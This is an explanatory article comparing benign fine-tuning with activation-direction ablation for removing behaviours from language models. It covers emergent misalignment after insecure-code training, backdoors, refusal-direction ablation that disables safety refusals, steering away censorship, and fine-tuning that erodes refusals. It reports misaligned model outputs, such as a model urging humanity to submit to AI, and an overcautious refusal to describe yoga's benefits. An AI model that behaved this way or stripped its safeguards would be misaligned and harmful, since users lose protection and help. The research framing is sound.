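# Removing learned behaviours from language models: fine-tuning on benign data compared with ablating activation directions

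## How the two methods work and how their results are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that then stay the same for every prompt. The model processes a prompt layer by layer, combining the weights with the input to produce intermediate vectors called activations, which differ between prompts. Developers usually adapt a trained model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of example prompts and completions.

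Fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted behaviours. The examples may contain mistakes, an attacker may have planted some of them, or the model may apply a narrow lesson to other topics. One remedy is benign fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmless, correct completions from the same domain as the bad data or from another. The other is directional ablation, which changes the model's activations. Researchers look for a direction, a unit vector along which the activations differ depending on whether the behaviour is present, and set the activations' component along it to zero.

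### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times. The training program takes a few examples, computes the probability the model gives each token of the desired completions, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over every token yₜ of every completion, where x is the prompt. In full fine-tuning all the weights can change, so each weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W₀. Any change that makes the listed completions more probable increases the sum of log probabilities, whatever else it does to the model, so fine-tuning can have many side effects, good and bad.

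Many experiments use a cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced. It freezes W₀ and learns a correction in factored form:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 5,120, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter adjusts about 330,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. If the rank is 1, B is a single column b, and the adapter can only change the matrix's output along b, whatever the input.

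After training, one can add BA to W₀ to run the model at its usual speed, and can later subtract BA to recover W₀. If a bad adapter is still a separate file, deleting the file undoes the fine-tune. Repair is harder when the weights arrive already merged, or when the same fine-tune also taught something worth keeping.

How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on whether one compares learning or weights. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the singular value decompositions of the resulting weight matrices, which split each matrix into its main directions, and found very different structures.

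### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of narrow training having broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data becomes harmful more broadly. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model, according to a press summary in Japanese, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. When the researchers asked for philosophical reflections, it proposed that humanity should submit to artificial intelligence.

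The 20% comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate was 6% on a pre-registered set of 48 questions. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the prompts presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so it depends on the apparent intent behind the code and not only on the code's flaws.

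Models with public weights tend to show a weaker effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the recipe on Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found 6.6% of the coherent answers misaligned, near the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues had reported for it. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned under rank-32 LoRA but only 0.3% under full fine-tuning, so a finding about LoRA on insecure code may not hold for full fine-tuning. Bad medical advice made 25% of answers misaligned under LoRA and 22% under full fine-tuning. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code on the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those fine-tuned on the supposedly harmless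 educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

Why the behaviour spreads remains unclear, according to Nature Asia's English release on the paper. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. The training objective rewards only making the bad completions more likely. Shifting towards a malicious character does this, but it also brings out the character's other habits. If that is roughly right, one or a few directions could account for much of the misalignment, and ablation could target them.

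### Finding a direction

At each token position a language model carries one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write the work of layer ℓ as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

Here z_attn is the intermediate result of the layer's attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and z_mlp is the intermediate result of its multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Two output matrices write these results into the stream. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and its value after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

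The standard way to estimate a direction is to average the activations over examples that show the behaviour, average them over examples that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. If the two averages in a two-dimensional toy model are μ⁺ = (4, 3) and μ⁻ = (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). A real model yields a different vector at every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed candidates from 128 examples in each group and tested them on another 32 from each. They kept the candidate that switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, with little other change to the model.

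The direction depends on which examples go into the two groups. Drake and Eberstadt contrast misaligned with aligned answers from models that are already misaligned. This works only if the models misbehave often enough. They computed each direction from 38 to 177 misaligned answers, and one training run produced too few to define a direction. Nadaf's method doesn't need a misaligned model. It runs the unmodified model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as reckless and once after one that describes the writer as cautious. Since the response is identical, the difference in activations reflects the prompt's description of the writer. Nadaf also keeps four directions per layer instead of one, which together span a small subspace of the 5,120 dimensions. For backdoors, which are trained behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present in the input,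 Kim and colleagues contrast responses to prompts with and without the trigger.

Two reasonable methods of building a misalignment vector can give vectors with different effects, and a vector that causes misalignment when added to a model does not necessarily prevent it when ablated. Drake and Eberstadt built a second misalignment vector with the persona-vector procedure of Chen and colleagues (2025), using the model as it was before the bad fine-tune. Its cosine similarity with their own code-derived direction was only 0.35 to 0.55. Adding this second vector to other models caused misalignment, but when they ablated it from a model trained on bad medical advice, 27.3% of answers remained misaligned, compared with 10.1% after ablating that model's own direction.

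A difference of means yields one direction for a contrast the researcher chose beforehand, while a sparse autoencoder yields many directions. The autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, or latents, from a long list. Because so few latents are active at once, a person can often guess what one stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o. From 2.1 million latents they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The top one, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. The autoencoder gives researchers a readable label for a direction and a way to find it without choosing a contrast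 first. However, someone has to train the autoencoder, and the steering test still requires questions that bring out the misbehaviour.

### Ablation, steering and weight orthogonalisation

Write h for a residual-stream vector and v for the unit vector of the unwanted direction. The component of h along v is the dot product h·v. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that component:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

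Steering against the behaviour subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction, whatever the component happens to be:

h′ = h − αv

If h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose component along v is 0. Steering with α = 4 subtracts (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (0.6, −2.2), whose component is −1.4, so the vector now points away from the behaviour. Setting α = 2.6 would reduce this vector's component to 0, but a token whose component was 0.5 would then end up at −2.1. Repeating the ablation would change nothing, while repeating the subtraction with α = 4 would lower the first vector's component to −5.4. For a subspace of several directions, ablation subtracts the component along each of them, provided that they are at right angles to one another.

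The difference between subtracting a direction and projecting it out may have practical consequences. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction while training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. With random vectors of the same length, it was 15.5 to 19.4%. Ablating the direction from a 32B model already trained on the same data reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Nadaf attributes the opposite outcomes to the difference between subtraction and projection. This is plausible, but the experiments also differ in model size and in when the intervention was applied. Drake and Eberstadt's interpretation is that the optimiser compensates for the subtraction during training by moving the model further along the direction.

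Ablation as described has to run every time the model produces a token. Weight orthogonalisation makes it permanent. It edits each matrix W that writes to the residual stream so that the matrix can no longer write along v:

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

I is the identity matrix, and vvᵀ is the matrix that projects a vector onto v. In the example, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it turns a column (3, 1) of W into (1.44, −1.08), the same result as before. Arditi and colleagues prove that the edit is equivalent to ablating v at every layer and token position if it covers all the matrices that write to the stream (the embeddings and the outputs of attention and perceptron) and any output biases. If the edit covers only some layers, the others can still write along v.

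### When each method can act

A developer may be able to intervene during the bad fine-tune, after it, or each time the model generates an answer. The comparison also includes two other preventive techniques. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to learn it, then removes the direction when the model is used. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the behaviour generalises less.

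| Method | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | After the bad fine-tune | Correct completions; the ability to train the model |
| Weight orthogonalisation | Once, after the bad fine-tune | A direction; write access to the weights |
| Ablation or steering at generation | Whenever the model answers | A direction; access to the activations |
| Ablation during training | During the bad fine-tune | A direction; control of the training run |
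| Preventative steering | During the bad fine-tune | A direction; control of the training run |
| Inoculation prompting | During the bad fine-tune | Freedom to edit the training prompts |

"The training data cannot be changed" can describe several situations. A developer who must train on a flawed dataset may still be able to train on good answers afterwards. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither the original data nor the original weights. Kim and colleagues assume this second situation for backdoors, where the defender has only the finished model's weights and knowledge of the trigger. A customer who can reach a model only through a text interface cannot use any method that needs activations.

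Training-time ablation requires a direction before the training run that would reveal it. One can do a trial run, let the model learn the unwanted behaviour, and extract the direction from the result. Or one can extract it from the model before fine-tuning, as Nadaf does, and hope that the fine-tuned model would use the same direction.

### Scoring the answers

Experiments on emergent misalignment produce thousands of free-text answers, and a second language model, the judge, grades them. In the protocol of Betley and colleagues, which Drake and Eberstadt and Nadaf also follow, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. Answers that score under 30 for alignment count as misaligned, provided that they reach 50 or more for coherence. The coherence filter is necessary because a strong intervention can make a model produce gibberish, which a judge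 may well give a low alignment score.

The filter can also produce misleading results. Nadaf added a misalignment subspace to the activations of an unmodified model at increasing strength. At one strength, 45.4% of answers counted as misaligned and 98% were coherent. At the next, the misaligned share fell to 5.4%, but only 4.7% of answers were still coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. The drop was not a recovery, so misalignment rates should be reported together with coherence rates.

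The misalignment rate also depends on which answers are included in the denominator. Betley and colleagues divide by the coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, which lowers the Coder model's rate from 6.6% to 4.8%. Models trained on code may also answer a question about politics with a program. For one rank-1 adapter, Drake and Eberstadt found that 10.4% of all answers were misaligned, but 15.8% of those in prose. Nadaf discards answers on the topic of the bad training data, to avoid counting narrow learning as broad misalignment, and in one comparison this lowered the rate from 33.7% to 22.6%. Wang and colleagues use a stricter grader that counts only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and they replace incoherent answers with new samples. The same 10% rate in two studies can therefore describe quite different models. It is much safer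 to compare arms within a study that one judge scored in the same way.

Judges are reasonably accurate, but their scores are coarse. Drake and Eberstadt checked theirs against GPT-4o on 678 answers and found 97.8% agreement about which were misaligned. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 77.7% of that sample, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Their own blind labels matched the judge on 176 of 200 answers. More troublingly, Nadaf found that the judge gave more than four fifths of a misaligned model's answers an alignment score of either 20 or 30, the two values on either side of the cut-off. A slight shift in the judge's scoring could therefore greatly change the measured rate of misalignment.

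Almost any large change to the activations alters what a model writes, so researchers test whether an effect depends on the specific direction used. They repeat the operation with a random direction, matched in length for steering or in number of dimensions for ablation. In Drake and Eberstadt's ablation of the medical model, misalignment stayed near 22% with the random control but fell to 9.8% with the model's own direction.

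Ablating a random direction is a weak control. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/5,120 of a vector's squared length, so ablating it removes almost nothing. A direction estimated from data may account for far more, and ablating it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges that the random subspaces in those experiments match the real one in rank but not in the share of the activations they account for. Drake and Eberstadt include a better comparison. They also took a real misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it in the medical model, which did not remove the medical model's misalignment.

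A fall in misalignment also has to be weighed against what else the model lost. Experimenters therefore test the narrow task, the specific behaviour that the fine-tuning data teaches, and often general abilities. Losing the narrow task is welcome if the task was writing insecure code, but it is a serious drawback if the data mixed a useful skill with a bad habit. For backdoors, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the trigger produces its intended output.

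### Suppression and removal

A model that gives no misaligned answers to the usual questions may have had the behaviour suppressed rather than removed, in which case it can return under other prompts or interventions. Some repaired models, for instance, are conditionally misaligned, meaning they behave badly only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that one of their own repairs only suppressed the misalignment. After they fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on good health advice, its broad misalignment nearly vanished, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model they had repaired with secure code.

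Nadaf tried to measure whether an edit to a model's weights removes a misaligned disposition or only suppresses it. The experiment removed a misalignment subspace from weight matrices that write to the residual stream, then added the subspace back to the activations at increasing strength. Nadaf measured the effect as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a greater strength than in the unedited model, but it took the same strength, 0.15. When Nadaf estimated the subspace again in the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space that the edit was supposed to have removed. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the behaviour. The experiment tested only one way of choosing which weights to edit, and it measured the probabilities of answers without having any generated answers judged.

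Adding the same subspace makes a model misaligned even if it has never seen bad data, so if the behaviour returns when the subspace is added to a repaired model, that does not show that the model kept what it learned from the bad data. No model could then meet the definition of removal, taken literally. It is fairer to compare the repaired model with the model before the bad fine-tune, and to count the behaviour as removed if it is now as hard to bring out as it was then.

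## Refusals: ablated on purpose, eroded by ordinary fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. Whether a refusal is unwanted depends on the request and on who is judging. Most people want a model to refuse to help with a crime, but many object when it won't say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Refusals are easy to provoke and fairly easy to recognise, so there is a lot of evidence on how directional ablation and benign fine-tuning affect them. Directional ablation began as a way of removing refusals, while benign fine-tuning often weakens them unintentionally.

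### One direction for refusal

Directional ablation of refusals goes back to June 2024, when Arditi and colleagues tested it on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they derived a direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating it at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A single direction was therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

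The side effects were small. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Ablation removed the trained habit of refusing, but the models still followed instructions, including instructions to be careful. The ablated Llama-2 models produced far fewer harmful answers with Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, than without it.

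### Why ablation can do too little or too much

Ablation is less reliable than these results suggest. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) removed the refusal direction at only the last layer of eight instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B's text collapsed into repetition on half of the prompts.

Dang and Ngo trace both failures to a component that activations share across all text. At the last layer, activations cluster around a common vector far from zero, whatever the text is about. Ablation removes each activation's component along the refusal direction, measured from zero. If that direction partly overlaps the common vector, ablation changes every activation, including those of harmless text.

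A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the first coordinate be the component that all text shares and the second be the refusal signal. Suppose harmless prompts average (10, 0) and harmful ones (4, 8). The difference is (−6, 8), which gives the unit vector v = (−0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 4 along v and the harmless average has a component of −6. Removing these components moves both averages to (6.4, 4.8). The refusal signal is still more than half its original strength for harmful prompts, and it has risen from 0 to 4.8 for harmless ones. Ablating a difference of means always moves both averages to the same point, but that point need not be where the harmless average was.

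The proposed correction, centred ablation, removes the shared part from the direction before ablating it. If m is the unit vector along the average harmless activation, the new direction is v − (v·m)m, rescaled to length 1. In the example, m = (1, 0), so the new direction is (0, 1). Ablating it leaves the harmless average at (10, 0) and moves the harmful average to (4, 0).

In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine between the activations and the uncorrected direction averaged −0.28 on harmless prompts and 0.32 on harmful ones. After centring, the averages were 0.00 and 0.58, and the share of answers that opened with a refusal fell from 86% to 19%. In Gemma-2-9B, centring reduced collapsed text from 50% of outputs to 1%. Centring did not make the model much more compliant, because many answers that no longer opened with a refusal became refusals a few sentences later.

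Standard benchmarks would have missed most of the changes to ordinary text. Uncorrected ablation substantially rewrote 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to harmless prompts, but no intervention moved any model's score by more than 0.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that only measures which of four letters the model picks. The rewritten answers were not usually worse, according to a model that compared them with the originals. Automatic judges can also mislead, since one widely used classifier labelled 1.7% of Gemma-2-9B's collapsed outputs harmful and another labelled 98.3% harmful.

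These experiments cover only the last layer, where the effect on the next token can be calculated exactly. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer, so the 86% doesn't contradict their results. The last-layer tests also suggest that refusal is well suited to ablation, because whether a model refuses depends on a few tokens. When Dang and Ngo tried to remove emotional tone, which is spread over a whole text, the judged emotion shifted by only 2.9 points on average.

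### Steering away political refusals

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects, and many open models refuse questions about them. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) was an early attempt to undo this. It studied small reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training them on the larger model's outputs. The 7B version refused 32% of politically sensitive prompts and 23% of harmful ones. It also skipped its usual written reasoning on 75% of the sensitive prompts. In about 44% of cases it skipped the reasoning but used no refusal phrase, so counting phrases like "I'm sorry" would have missed these answers, which often followed the government's position.

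Cyberey and Evans combined ablation with steering. They first set the component along a refusal direction to its value for neutral prompts, then shifted it towards compliance. In tests on safety-trained models, the first step alone left the probability of refusing a harmful request at around one half, because it removed the signal for compliance as well as the signal for refusal. Adding the shift brought the probability below 10% for most models.

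García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, applied a similar approach to Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger reasoning model from Alibaba. They sampled five answers to each of several thousand prompts and had a second model judge whether each was a refusal, counting evasions and state-aligned answers as refusals. At each layer, they took the difference in mean activation between refused and answered prompts. Their best variant, which is ridge-regularised, multiplies this difference by (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations on answered prompts and λ is a small constant. This gives less weight to directions in which those activations vary a lot.

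An automatic search set the number of layers and the steering strength. Among settings that removed enough refusals, it selected the one that least changed the probabilities of 128 answers the model already gave without refusing. It always selected pure steering over a version that first projected the component out, so the results are evidence about subtracting a direction, not ablating it.

| Model | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused | MMLU-Pro engineering score |
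|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% | 76.88 → 67.70 |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% | 66.77 → 66.15 |
| 4B, non-reasoning | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% | 61.61 → 61.20 |

Steering the 80B model removed about three quarters of its political refusals and apparently none of its safety refusals. Its score fell by a considerable 9 points on engineering questions and by 3.4 points on philosophy. Scores on school mathematics, instruction following and health questions barely changed. García-Ferrero and colleagues had expected an appropriate refusal rate to be 30 to 40%, since some of the 340 test questions touch on incitement or serious crimes. The steered model refused 23.82% of them, so it may be answering a few questions that they thought it should refuse.

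The 99% figure is also the best of eight results on about 100 test prompts, so it probably overstates how cleanly the method separates the two kinds of refusal. With the other seven combinations of method and training prompts tried on the 80B model, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92%. In the 4B models the separation clearly failed. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while large ones represent the two kinds differently. That would explain the pattern, but the 80B model also has a different architecture, and three models are too few to tell whether size is the cause.

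They also argue that refusal is not really one-dimensional, because the ten largest entries of their vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. This doesn't follow, since a single direction can have thousands of non-zero entries, just as the direction (0.6, 0.8) has two. To show that refusal needs several directions, they would have to show that it survives the removal of the first.

### What the models answer once they stop refusing

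García-Ferrero and colleagues measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were true. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked at the content of the answers. Frank extracted a political direction in four models from prompts about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, matched with similar prompts on uncensored subjects, and removed it:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

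Frank reports that three of the models then gave accurate answers, but the evidence is thin. Raters labelled 32 answers from before the intervention and 32 from after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. The three models had refused only 4 to 10% of such prompts before the intervention, and one of them, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, has no Chinese censorship to remove. The result shows that the intervention did little harm to these models, but it is weak evidence that the intervention uncovered suppressed facts.

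The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to make things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and 14% were entirely off topic. Only 1% were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model's political direction also carrying facts about the events, so that removing the direction removes those facts too.

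The strength of the intervention may also be a cause. With α = 1 the formula is ordinary ablation, but Frank's runs on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. These values reverse the component, leaving it at its original size when α = 2 and at 19 times that size when α = 20. Removing a safety-refusal direction from the same model produced no wrong events, which supports Frank's explanation, but the political direction may have been more sensitive to overshooting.

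Models that never refuse can still be heavily censored, so a fall in refusals is weak evidence that anyone has removed the censorship. Frank gave successive Qwen models 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese and had another model score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 4 of the 16 and scored 4.83 on the rest. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and scored 5.00. On comparable events in Western history, such as the Kent State shootings, all of these models scored about 1. The exact scores are uncertain because the judge model tended to label answers as politically slanted when a human rater considered them only incomplete. In a related task, the human agreed with 14 of the 43 "evasive" labels it gave. Still, the gap between Chinese and Western subjects is too large for these errors to explain.

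*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compared ablation with fine-tuning on two censored Qwen3 models. The researchers asked 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics, ten times each, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The ablated models were public versions whose makers had removed the refusal direction from the weights and then fine-tuned lightly to repair any damage. The researchers fine-tuned the original models themselves, using examples of honest answers that did not concern the censored topics.

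| Model | Refusals | Answers containing a falsehood | Known facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, unmodified | 6.4% | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, ablated | 0.8% | 23.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, honesty fine-tuning | 4.1% | 32.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unmodified | 17.6% | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ablated | 0.6% | 57.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty fine-tuning | 0.9% | 37.0% | 52.3% |

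On the 8B model, both methods nearly eliminated refusals, but ablation increased the share of answers with falsehoods while fine-tuning reduced it. Part of the increase comes from removing refusals, which can't contain false claims. If the percentages include refusals in the total, ablation raised the false share of the answers actually given from about 55% to 58%, so it barely changed the model's tendency to give false answers. On the 32B model, ablation did better than fine-tuning on every measure, so neither method is better in general.

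The choice of questions probably put ablation at a disadvantage. Casademunt and colleagues selected questions that tended to draw false answers rather than outright refusals, and they expect ablation to do much better on questions the models always refuse. Ablating a refusal direction makes sense when the problem is refusal, but a model that has learned to give false answers needs a different direction or better training examples.

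### Retraining DeepSeek-R1 on uncensored answers

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove political censorship from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with fine-tuning alone. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes a version trained further to answer questions the original avoided. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. The hard part was finding accurate, well-reasoned answers, and Perplexity has not disclosed their source.

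Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human annotators and model judges, and reports that the model was fully uncensored and matched the original in mathematics and reasoning. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller 70B version with a method that searches for refused topics instead of relying on a fixed list. The unquantised model remained uncensored, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions came back when they ran it in quantised form, with its weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory.

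Rounding a model's weights doesn't add any knowledge of Chinese politics, so the refusals must have survived the retraining in some form. If a behaviour counts as removed only when it can't return, Perplexity's training merely suppressed at least some of the censorship. This is only one model, but people who download large models very often quantise them, so it's worth testing a repaired model in the version that will actually run.

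### Refusals lost by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals that the developer wanted to keep. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday requests with helpful answers, could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with learning to be harmless.

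Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested benign fine-tuning on a much larger scale, making 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with only 200 training steps each. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 34 to 59% after LoRA training that weakened its refusals, and with up to 84% after full fine-tuning.

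The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Among the LoRA runs on the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics data raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed could also change harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

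To test whether the fine-tuned models still represented harmfulness, Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

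The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that separate the user's request from the model's answer. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank there to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in those whose refusals had not. Some change at this position is normal, because the model computes the first token of its answer there. A probe for request length also lost accuracy at this position, but the harmfulness gap tracked the loss of refusals much more closely than the probe's accuracy did.

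This is evidence against forgetting as the main cause. The activations still carry the information that a request is harmful, but less of it reaches the point where the answer begins. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns recognition into refusal, and that this explains why safety training is easy to damage and easy to restore. However, a probe can only show that the activations carry the information, not that the model uses it.

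The effect is sometimes welcome. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on Alpaca made their censored Qwen models more truthful about Chinese politics, although Alpaca has nothing to do with the subject. Honesty scores fell when they used the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek's model. Benign fine-tuning can therefore loosen both wanted and unwanted restrictions, and its effect depends on who wrote the answers as well as what they are about. A developer who uses it to repair some other behaviour should measure refusals of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, over several training runs. There is also some reason to train on correct answers to narrow tasks rather than on general instruction data.

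## GPT-4o trained on insecure code: realigned by a few hundred good examples

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals within 200 steps, and it can undo bad training even faster. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code, and reversed most of the misalignment with 35 steps of this fine-tuning. They also steered this model, and several others trained on bad advice, away from activation directions linked to misalignment, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. They published the study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

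### The misaligned models

Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, with 6,000 examples per model. For the insecure-code model, they had GPT-4o write one secure and one vulnerable set of new answers to the coding requests from Betley and colleagues. GPT-4o also wrote questions on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. One subtly wrong answer recommends that a person who gets nosebleeds in the sauna take aspirin beforehand, but aspirin makes bleeding more likely.

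The misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 questions that a GPT-4o judge rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of how evil they are. The insecure-code model scored 17.7%, and a model trained on subtly wrong health advice scored 61.5%. Models trained on the correct answers scored about zero. The insecure-code model's score may be lower partly because it often replied with code, which the judge does not count as misaligned. The team tried to repair only this model by fine-tuning, and did not test whether a model at 60% would recover as easily.

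### Retraining on secure code or health advice

Researchers further trained the insecure-code model on good examples, in batches of four. One run used secure code and the other used correct health advice.

| Steps | Examples seen | Misalignment, secure code | Misalignment, health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
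| 30 | 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Most of the fall came within the first 20 steps in both runs. The remaining 0.1% in the secure-code run was a single ambiguous case.

The published figures for the number of examples differ. Wang and colleagues give 120 in their text and 200 in a table, while 35 steps of four examples each make 140. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 steps and 120 examples, which is consistent with four examples per step.

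Whichever figure is right, the repair was larger than the number of examples suggests. The bad fine-tune processed 64 examples per step, so its 6,000 examples took about 94 steps. The repair used about 2% as many examples but more than a third as many updates to the weights. It still took very little compute, and a developer could check 140 answers by hand.

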